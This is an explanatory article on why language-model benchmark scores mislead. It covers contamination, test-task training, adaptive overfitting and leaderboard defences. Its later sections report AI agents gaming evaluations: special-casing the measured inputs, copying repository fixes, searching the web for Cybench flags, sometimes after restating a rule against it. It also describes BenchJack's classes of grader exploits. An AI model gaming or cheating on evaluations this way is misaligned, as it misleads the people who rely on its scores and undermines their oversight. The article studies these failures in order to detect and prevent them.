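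The probe therefore shows that all three models had trained on material that the benchmark draws on, and that at least two had very probably seen repairs. It does not show how much this raised any model's score. OpenAI did not publish the number of items with strong signs of contamination, or compare scores with and without them. GPT-5.2's 31 passes on items that OpenAI considered nearly impossible make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which gives some idea of the possible scale. But memory may not explain all of those passes, and it may also have helped with sound items. A clean result would not have proved much either, because a model that recites nothing in 15 turns may still have learned something useful from an item.

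Companies have since begun to mention memorisation in footnotes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside SWE-Bench Pro in its results table and, according to Ganhotra, explained in the note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on that benchmark, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3%. In its launch announcement for Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds when those problems are excluded. This helps customers decide whether to upgrade from Opus 4.6 but is little help in comparing Claude with GPT-5.5, because Anthropic gave neither the number of flagged problems nor the score without them.

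### What happens when a team trains on the test

Measuring how leaked test items affect a score requires adding them to the training data in known amounts. Godey and colleagues did this with their own models and called the contaminated versions "Garlic". They took a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained it further on 100 billion tokens of text. The text combined the ordinary training mixture with test items from the benchmarks they used for evaluation, including copies with the answer options reordered. They varied the share of test items up to 75%. At the higher shares, training repeated the test items hundreds of times.

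Across twelve English and French tests, the average score rose from 57.0% for the uncontaminated version to 65.2% for the released Garlic model. Scores rose from 43.4% to 62.1% on MMLU and from 41.8% to 71.9% on a test of common sense, but did not improve on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. A larger model with 24 billion parameters gained 15 points on average, which brought it level with much stronger models of similar size.

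These gains are large but smaller than one might expect from training on the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model caught up with Qwen2, a Chinese model of about the same size, only when test items made up 16% of the training mixture. The Inria team thinks the ordinary text in the mixture kept the model from memorising the tests. When test items exceeded 75%, the model did memorise them, and its scores collapsed if the prompt differed even slightly from the wording used in training. Accidental contamination involves far smaller amounts, so its effect may be smaller too. However, the team notes other research in which models trained on test items early seemed able to memorise them completely.

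Contamination also did little or no harm to the models' accuracy on tests they had not seen. When test items made up 16% of the training mixture, accuracy on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%. On three other unseen tests, it changed by less than two points. The CareQA gain probably came from some relevant knowledge in the leaked questions and a lot of practice at answering questions of that type. A new benchmark may therefore fail to expose a contaminated model, because the model may do better on that one as well.

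To test writing quality, the team had each model continue short stories and used another model to rate the results. Coherence, style and originality each dropped by roughly half a point as the share of test items rose to 50%, while grammar hardly changed. Test items may not have caused the whole drop, because the baseline model had also missed 400 billion tokens of other training that the Garlic models received.

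### Practising the format

Training on material that resembles a benchmark's format or subject can raise a model's score even when the material contains no test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this *training on the test task*. Some developers add exercises with instructions and answers to a model's main training data, or rewrite web text as questions and answers. Others choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark results, which can favour test-like material even if nobody deliberately selects it.

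To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report such practices, and fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy and $C$ is the amount of computation used to train it. The constant $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ marks the point at which models start to do better than that. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same amount of computation. The value of $\theta$ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

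They then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and $\theta$ shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The average model moved 4.8 places in the rankings on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one model moved 21 places.

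This result alone doesn't rule out that training on 600,000 mathematics problems taught the older models what the newer ones already knew. For MMLU, a second experiment makes that explanation unlikely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the models on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, whose usual format doesn't list the answer options. Instead, the evaluator checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, a gap about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, its gap disappeared. Leaked questions can't easily explain this, because the questions stayed the same. The newer models were better at multiple choice but didn't necessarily know more.

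A later study, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), provides better evidence for mathematics. Wang and Heckel compared a mathematical model from the Qwen family with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the published results, those versions led by 27 points on average. The lead almost vanished after Wang and Heckel gave every model one solved example and let it practise on the test questions without the answers, rewarding it when it agreed with its own most frequent answer. One solved example can't teach much mathematics, so the original model must have had most of the ability already. A few versions, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

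Wang and Heckel's method trains models on the test questions themselves, because the results of ordinary extra training depend heavily on the material. On one mathematics test, the same model's accuracy varied by more than 16 points with the choice of training set. Training on test questions resembles the problem the method is supposed to correct, so Wang and Heckel trained models on one half of a test and measured them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

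Equal preparation also makes benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after training each model for each test. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The training raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in preparation. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same holds for the largest models.

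### Preparation or cheating

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare. A ban on training language models for the test task would be even harder to enforce, because no one can draw a clear line between practice for a test and practice for the work it represents. For example, learning to follow instructions and answer questions directly helps a model on tests, but people also want models with these skills.

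Whether the practice misleads anyone depends on what a developer claims the score shows. A customer who wants to use a model as it is should care how well it performs now, however it was trained, and Zhang and colleagues agree that ordinary testing suits that purpose. But a higher MMLU score can mislead when a developer offers it as proof that a model knows more, or that a new training method makes better use of computation. After the correction, the progress models had made since November 2023 for a given amount of computation was about a sixth as large as it had appeared. A researcher relying on the raw scores might credit a new method with gains that came from multiple-choice practice.

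Equal preparation is a reasonable remedy for such comparisons, but it has practical limits. The evaluator needs suitable practice material, which is scarce in specialised fields such as medicine, and has to pay for the extra training of every model. The evaluator also needs access to each model's parameters to retrain it. Some developers publish them, but the companies with the strongest models generally keep theirs private.

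## What happens when one test is used again and again

A developer can inflate a benchmark score without seeing the questions, because every score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose an organiser keeps 500 true-or-false questions secret and returns only the number of correct answers on each answer sheet. A developer submits a sheet, gets 261 right, changes the answer to question 1 and submits again. If the count rises to 262, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 260, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer can work out the whole answer key in about 500 submissions. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) compares the problem to the board game Mastermind and cites strategies that need fewer guesses.

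Everyday model development has the same structure, though nobody does it quite like this. A team changes a prompt, a setting or a training recipe, checks the score and keeps the change if the score went up. Some of these changes improve the model while others happen to suit the items in that test, and the team can't tell which are which from the score alone. *Adaptive overfitting* is the score inflation that builds up when developers repeatedly adjust a system in response to its score on the same test.

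### How fast the error can grow

The simplest case has no feedback at all. A developer fixes $k$ systems in advance and then tests them all on the same $N$ items. Each measured score differs from the system's true accuracy by luck, and the chance that any of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for the error gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2N}}.$$

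With 500 items, the largest error is at most 6.1 points for one system, 9.1 points for 100 systems and 11.4 points for 10,000. This limit grows slowly as more systems are tested, like $\sqrt{(\log k)/N}$ for $k$ systems and $N$ items.

The formula holds only if the developer chooses every system before testing any of them, so it fails once a system depends on earlier scores. We can repair it by counting every system the developer might have ended up testing. If the developer learns only "better" or "worse" after each test, $k$ tests can produce $2^k$ different sequences of results, each of which may lead to a different system. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ makes the logarithm proportional to $k$, so the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/N}$. For 100 tests on 500 items, the limit on the error rises from 9 points to about 27.

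### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a developer who knows nothing about the subject can produce errors that grow at this faster rate. The developer fills in answer sheets at random, submits them all, and keeps those that score above 50%. The final sheet answers each question the way most of the kept sheets did.

With 500 true-or-false questions, luck typically moves a random sheet about 2.2 points away from 50%. The kept sheets average just under 52%, so each of their answers is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. One such hint is nearly worthless, but a majority vote over many independent hints is much more reliable. The approximate scores are:

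| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote of the kept sheets | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 79% | 50% |

When $k$ is small compared with $N$, the vote beats guessing by about $22.5\sqrt{k/N}$ points. Picking the best single sheet gains much less, because it uses one lucky result and ignores the information in the others.

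Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 true-or-false labels, of which 4,000 counted toward a public leaderboard. The public score climbed steadily while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Rounding the published scores doesn't help much, because the attack still works if scores are accurate to within $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 4.5 points for 500 items. Someone could do something like this in good faith, since Feldman and colleagues point out that the voting rule resembles standard methods for combining several weak models into a stronger one.

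### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish fewer scores. Their Ladder mechanism compares each submission's error with the team's best error so far. If the new error is lower by more than a set margin $\eta$, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous score, so a team gets the same response whether its submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

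The error lies between 0 and 1, so the displayed figure can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, or 20 times if the margin is 5 points. There are then far fewer than $2^k$ possible histories, and with a suitable margin the leaderboard's error grows no faster than

$$\left(\frac{\log(kN)}{N}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of submissions now affects the error only through its logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{(\log k)/N}$, which leaves some room for improvement. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) closed part of the gap by adding randomness.

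For small tests, the guarantee is nearly useless. With 500 items and 100 submissions, the theorem allows an error of more than 40 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder does much better in practice. In the simulated attack, its error stayed within what luck alone would produce, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by chance. Blum and Hardt also reran a contest on predicting photo quality, hosted by the company Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. This shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it helps, because the contestants had hardly overfitted.

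A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to $1/\varepsilon^3$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the organiser will accept. Halving that error takes eight times as many items.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout* for a single analyst. The analyst works freely on the training data but can reach the test data only through a program called Thresholdout. For each idea, the program compares the result on the training data with the result on the test data. If the two are close, it only confirms this. If they differ, the analyst has overfitted to the training data, and the program returns a figure with random noise added. Most answers are only confirmations,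 so they reveal very little. The analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in $N$, as long as they overfit at most on the order of $N^2$ times.

Both methods need someone to keep the answers private and make every developer test through the same system, so they can't protect a benchmark whose answers are on the internet. Thresholdout also needs training data from the same source as the test. A Kaggle contest provides that, but when a language model trained on the web is tested on exam questions, there is no matching training set.

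### ImageNet and Kaggle

According to the worst-case theory, ImageNet scores should have become unreliable, because researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 pictures and had probably run thousands more tests while tuning their models.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by making a new version of the test. Like ImageNet's makers, they collected pictures from the photo website Flickr, using a similar upload period, and gave paid online workers the original instructions. The new test had 10,000 pictures. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories.

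Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, while sampling error was only about one point. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The loss equaled roughly five years of progress when measured by whether any of five guesses was right.

But the order of the models hardly changed, which is difficult to explain by adaptive overfitting. Later models came out of more years of tuning on the same pictures, so they should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. The new ImageNet accuracy closely followed the line

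$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2,$$

with both accuracies in percent. A model that was one point better on the old test was on average 1.11 points better on the new one. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were simply a little harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool, the original scores came back almost exactly. If so, even a careful attempt to copy a test can change its difficulty by more than ten points.

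Kaggle contests avoid that problem by splitting each test set into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of adaptive overfitting. In the largest contests scored by accuracy, which had up to 35,000 submissions, the two scores differed by at most about one point, even among the top tenth of submissions.

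Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps. One hadn't split its data randomly, and the other four had test sets that were very small, such as 90 public items, or that came from very few people, such as thousands of recordings from only seven. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. SWE-bench Verified has 500 and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500, so they may not hold up as well as the large tests did. Kaggle's contestants also had a reason not to chase the public score, because they knew the private part would decide the prize, but companies that quote their scores on public benchmarks don't have that reason.

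The theory was so pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible developer, while real developers mostly look for large improvements. Blum and Hardt note that an analyst who uses the test only to check whether a new system clearly beats the old one is in effect running the Ladder. Overfitting is also slower when each item has more possible answers. Feldman and colleagues prove that with $m$ equally likely answers per item, a given amount of overfitting takes at least about $m$ times as many tests as with two. They also deliberately tried to overfit ImageNet, starting from a good model's predictions, and gained only about 3 points in 5,000 tests. On a true-or-false test of the same size, random guessing and a majority vote would gain about 7 points.

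This protection shrinks as models improve. Feldman and colleagues advise counting only the items that are still hard to classify and the answers that are still plausible for each. A large benchmark on which models get nearly everything right therefore gives only as much protection as a small one.

### Rankings rather than scores

The remade ImageNet kept the old categories and the old source of pictures, and the models tested on it had all trained on ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether models would rank in the same order on a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible. Like ImageNet's training set, ImageNot has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, but none of the categories are the same. The pictures come from a huge crawl of the web. Software chose them by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the categories, and nobody checked the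 labels.

Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine image classifier designs from scratch on ImageNot, from the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom to recent ones, giving each the same tuning budget. Accuracies were much lower than on ImageNet, about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%. But the designs ranked in the same order, and each one's relative improvement over earlier designs was about the same. If researchers had competed on ImageNot in the 2010s, they might well have picked the same winners.

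In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, "model A classifies pictures better than model B" is a finding that other researchers can reproduce, while "model A classifies 83% of pictures correctly" is a fact about one collection of pictures. This also explains why benchmarks can tolerate a good deal of error. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that, when annotators are unreliable, a benchmark maker should collect one label for each picture instead of several. The resulting errors lower every model's score without favouring any of them. The faulty programming tests described earlier can favour some models, because a model that has memorised the repair can pass them.

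Rankings are not always reliable, even in image classification. Salaudeen and Hardt chose model designs that marked notable shifts, and models closer in performance would probably swap places more often. They cite an earlier study in which rankings carried over less cleanly to some small, old datasets. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against improved labels. The old score predicted the new one well among the weaker half of the models, but less well among the best, several of which agreed with the improved labels more closely than ImageNet's own labels did. Past that point, a higher ImageNet score may partly come from copying the labels' mistakes.

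### Do rankings hold for language models?

The ImageNot comparison gave every design the same training data. Language models, however, differ in how much they have been trained for a given test, and this can change their ranking. Wang and Heckel found that two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models differently until every model had been trained for each test. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem within single model families. Tests that had disagreed strongly agreed almost perfectly once the models were equally prepared, and one number per model then accounted for almost all the scores on their 24 benchmarks.

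A stable order therefore seems to exist, at least for the fairly small models in these studies, but published scores often don't show it. Readers can't easily correct for this because, as Zhang et al. point out, most developers publish no figures on how much their training data overlap with the tests.

Hardt's essay also notes that when developers combine many tests into one ranking, as they now often do, the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tests. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads. Now add two weaker models that lose to both on the first two tests but finish behind B and ahead of A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's remain 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead even though neither model has changed.

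There is less direct evidence on adaptive overfitting itself. The nearest thing to a remade ImageNet is GSM1k, and the leading models' results on it suggest that heavy use of GSM8K hadn't greatly inflated their scores. But those models were answering questions, and developers increasingly let models revise a piece of work repeatedly in response to its score.

### When a model does the searching

In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard". Hill-climbing means changing a system step by step and keeping the changes that raise the score. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studies what happens when a language model does the hill-climbing.

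Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, had to speed up *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics chip. Of the 22 tasks, 10 came from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. In each round, the model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed feedback on its speed and correctness. It then wrote a new version, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The score covered a few cases, such as particular problem sizes, and fell to zero if the program got any of them wrong. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winning program once on a case not measured in any of those rounds. The instructions required programs that worked for all cases, and nobody told the models to game the test.

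In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured cases. In 16 of those (30%), the gain didn't carry over. Some of the worst examples were:

| Task | Model | Speed on measured cases | Speed on the unmeasured case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs | Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× |
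| Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10× | 0.34× |
| LogUp-GKR, a cryptographic lookup check | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | wrong result |

The sumcheck program is a typical example. The parameter $d$ was 2 in every measured case. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for $d = 2$, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes, and left a slow general path for everything else. The task description forbade building such values into the program as constants. Opus 4.7 complied by having the program read $d$ when it ran and check whether it was 2.

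The multiplication program contains no such check. Opus 4.7 rewrote a routine in a way that sped up the program when it used the routine three times, as in the measured cases. In the unmeasured case, the program used it fifteen times, which overloaded the chip's fastest memory. Selecting for speed on the measured cases was enough to cause this failure. The model is very unlikely to have planned it, because its reasoning never mentioned the unmeasured case in ten rounds.

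Gallego attributes 9 of the 16 failures to performance tuned to the measured cases, 2 to wrong results on unmeasured cases, and 3 to strategies that suited only the measured data. In the remaining 2, the chip was already near its limit, so no program could have gone much faster. Excluding those 2 lowers the failure rate to 26%. However, three task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the unmeasured case, and in four runs models wrote special code for it. All four runs counted as successes. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated those tasks, the models no longer wrote this code. In one task, GPT-5.5's program had run 2.31 times as fast as the original on the disclosed case, but the program it wrote without the disclosure ran only 0.68 times as fast.

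Gallego also proves a bound, using the same count of possible histories as before. If the feedback contains $k$ bits in total and scores span a range $B$, then with probability $1 - \beta$ the measured score exceeds the true one by at most

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With ten rounds of "better" or "worse" feedback on three measured cases, the bound at 95% confidence is $r = 1.33B$, which is more than the whole range of the score and so guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing the score to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 cases, or about 67,000 with the detailed feedback the models received. The bound can't be much tighter, because a program that detects which case it is running can inflate its score at the same $\sqrt{k/N}$ rate.

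These results are compatible with the Kaggle study because the conditions differed. Kaggle's larger contests had thousands of test items and returned one number per submission, while Gallego's models had a few cases, detailed feedback, and programs that could read which case they were in. Many automated searches for better code are probably closer to Gallego's setup.

The 30% figure is rough because Gallego used one type of chip and ran each model once per task. When he repeated three of the Opus 4.7 runs, the innocent failure recurred in full, the sumcheck program failed again through a different shortcut, and the multiplication speed-up didn't recur. The other 37 of the 53 gains carried over. On LogUp-GKR, where Gemini's program gave a wrong result, successful programs ran 4.8 to 27 times as fast as the original, even though the unmeasured case used a different number system.

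## How systems score points without doing the task

The programs in Gallego's experiment attempted the task, even those that ran fast only on the measured cases. A model can also earn points without attempting it. *Reward hacking* means raising the score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task.

*Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* describes a task in which a model sees a few plants, each labelled toxic or safe, and has to write a rule that explains the labels. The intended rule is that plants with purple leaves are toxic, but the model can instead write that plant 1 is toxic, plant 2 is safe, and so on. A simple checker accepts this list because it agrees with every label. Renaming the plants and checking again exposes the shortcut, because the list depends on the old names and fails, while a real rule still works.

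### Why agents can reach the grader

A model taking a multiple-choice exam can influence the grader only through its answers. An agent, however, works on a computer, where it runs commands, edits files and often uses the internet. The benchmark then grades the agent by examining that computer, for instance by running tests on the code it left there. The agent can therefore sometimes change the evidence used to grade its work, as well as the work itself.

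SWE-bench applies the model's patch inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, then runs the tests in the same container and accepts the results. It restores the official test files before running the tests, so editing those files has no effect. But *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch can affect the reported results in other ways.

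An agent may also find the answer during the test. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, call this "solution contamination" and distinguish it from "grader gaming". Unlike training-data contamination, solution contamination can affect a benchmark newer than the model. The repaired code for SWE-bench is on the internet, and CAISI found two items that OpenAI's o3 had solved after looking at a newer version of the project.

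Models can learn to score points without doing the task even if nobody tells them to. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, including shortcuts. For this reason, NIST's *Background* to the CAISI study counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the instructions prohibited it. Either way, cheating invalidates the measurement and puts models that keep to the spirit of the instructions at an unfair disadvantage.

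If agents could exploit a benchmark, a high score on it might not reflect ability, but to show that a published score is wrong, someone has to examine the runs behind it. People did this for IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model. Its developers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues cite a finding that it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' change histories. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%, though it might have solved some of those items without copying.

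### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied known incidents of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, a system that directs an AI coding agent to look for these flaws in a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles anything a tested model controls. It then searches for flaws and writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving any task. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

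BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks of programming, web browsing and other computer work. Its programs got near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. On the tenth, AgentBench, a mix of several kinds of task, it fully exploited only the database tasks. The last column below counts the benchmarks in which each class of flaw was a main reason the exploits worked. Four benchmarks are counted twice because two classes were responsible in each.

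| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share a computer environment, or even a running program | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution in its files or at a public address | 2 |
| Running untrusted input | The grader executes something the agent supplied | 2 |
| Manipulable model grader | Text in the answer sways a grader that is itself a model | 0 |
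| Weak text matching | Expected words earn credit even if the answer is wrong | 1 |
| Gaps in scoring logic | Something easier than the task earns full credit | 1 |
| Relying on untrusted reports | The grader accepts test results or other signals that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | 0 |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor guide to how exposed a benchmark is, because one flaw in the shared grading system can make every task exploitable, while dozens of flaws in single tasks may hardly matter.

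The BenchJack audit shows that a high score alone cannot prove that a model solved any tasks. It doesn't show that published scores on the nine benchmarks are false. BenchJack had instructions to find an exploit and could study the grading code beforehand, while a model in an ordinary test has instructions to do the task and usually doesn't see that code.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. A second coding agent patched each one against the exploit BenchJack had found, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But BenchJack often found new exploits in the patched versions. Only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. When the agent and the grader share an environment, patching one exploit leaves others available, so the makers would have to redesign the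 test.

The team repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks that had responded well. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits, but a stronger attacker might still find one. The team had chosen these four because their basic design was sound, so the result doesn't suggest that every benchmark can be repaired this way.

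Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into a checklist for benchmark makers, with 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, handling of the agent's input, model graders, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. The seventh covers whether the makers have attacked their own benchmark before release.

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) built *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks. Their grader runs separately from the agent's workspace and receives only the finished files. Before release, they looked for weaknesses by telling agents to get high scores without doing the engineering, and in some trials they gave the agents the grader's code. They then ran 14 models on the tasks, for 2,912 attempts in all, and gave a score of zero to attempts in which deliberate cheating had affected the submitted work. This changed only eight scores and no model's rank.

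### How often models cheat unprompted

The security company Dreadnode tested whether models cheat without being prompted to. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to break into a system or analyse a file to find a secret string, the "flag". The puzzles come from past competitions, and many have solutions online. The models had a web search tool, and in the first set of runs their instructions didn't mention cheating.

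A judge model read the record of every run, and a program searched the same records for suspicious commands and web searches. The judge reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled the rest. The team checked 1,518 runs this way, including two further sets of runs with rules against cheating. They left out 23 runs in which one model had mostly ended its attempts without doing anything.

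With no rule against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks. They cheated in 78 of these 210 passes (37.1%), so they solved 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that never cheated, and it solved no tasks. Including failures, models tried to cheat on a third of the tasks, nearly always by searching the web for the puzzle's solution or flag. Searches for general hacking techniques didn't count as cheating.

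Cheating may have inflated the average score by less than 15 points, because a model that looked up a solution might have been able to solve the puzzle anyway. Kouremetis and colleagues also ran the models with an instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the answer or reading it from the test's own files, and those runs suggest that many could. The five models below had very different results with and without this instruction.

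| Model | Passed, no rule | Of these, without cheating | Passed, plain rule | Of these, without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 19 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

Without the rule, GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two cleanly, the worst ratio in the study. With the rule, it solved nine cleanly, so its original ten passes overstated its ability only slightly. Opus 4.8 had the fewest clean solutions of the four strongest models without the rule and the most with it. Discarding the cheated passes would have ranked it unfairly low for using a search tool it hadn't been told to avoid.

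Across all the models that Kouremetis and colleagues could compare, the plain rule raised the share of tasks solved cleanly to 36.0%. With a sterner version, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the share was 34.4%. The real inflation was therefore probably closer to 6 or 7 points than to 15. The figures for individual models are rough, because each model tried each puzzle only once per condition, and they estimate that chance can move a result by about four puzzles.

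The rules reduced cheating but didn't end it. Models tried to cheat on 33.0% of the tasks with no rule, 18.6% with the plain rule and 8.5% with the stern one. The number of runs with web searches for answers fell from 161 to 25, while the number with searches of the test environment for the flag rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs under the stern rule, the rule appeared in the model's reasoning before the model broke it.

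### Why NIST found so much less

Hamin and Edelman also looked for cheating on Cybench and found that models had cheated successfully in 0.3% of the recorded runs. CAISI identified four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. The two figures for Cybench, 0.3% and 37.1%, differ for several reasons.

CAISI calculated its percentage from all runs, while Dreadnode used only successful ones. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all its runs with no rule, still about fifty times CAISI's figure.

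CAISI was also stricter about what it counted. It reported a case only if the model solved the puzzle by using a flag or walkthrough from the web, and people confirmed each one. Dreadnode counted every pass in which the model searched for the solution or probed the test environment, even if that didn't supply the answer. CAISI calls its figure a lower bound, and it saw many more failed attempts. For example, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess was right.

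The conditions differed too. CAISI searched old records of models ranging from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5, most of them weaker agents than the ones Dreadnode tested. The agents it caught had reached the web through general programming tools, while Dreadnode supplied a search tool. Kouremetis and colleagues suspect that other evaluators' standard instructions may already discourage cheating, although they don't show that CAISI's did. They also cite a third audit, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. Like CAISI, that audit counted only successful cheating, so the choice of what to count probably explains a large part of the gap.

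Measured rates of cheating vary widely across tasks and models, so none of them is a general rate. CAISI found successful cheating in about 0.3% of runs on SWE-bench Verified but 4.8% on its version of CVE-Bench, where models sometimes crashed a server by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Kouremetis and colleagues report that METR, an evaluation group, saw reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% on research engineering tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models that had tools but no internet access.

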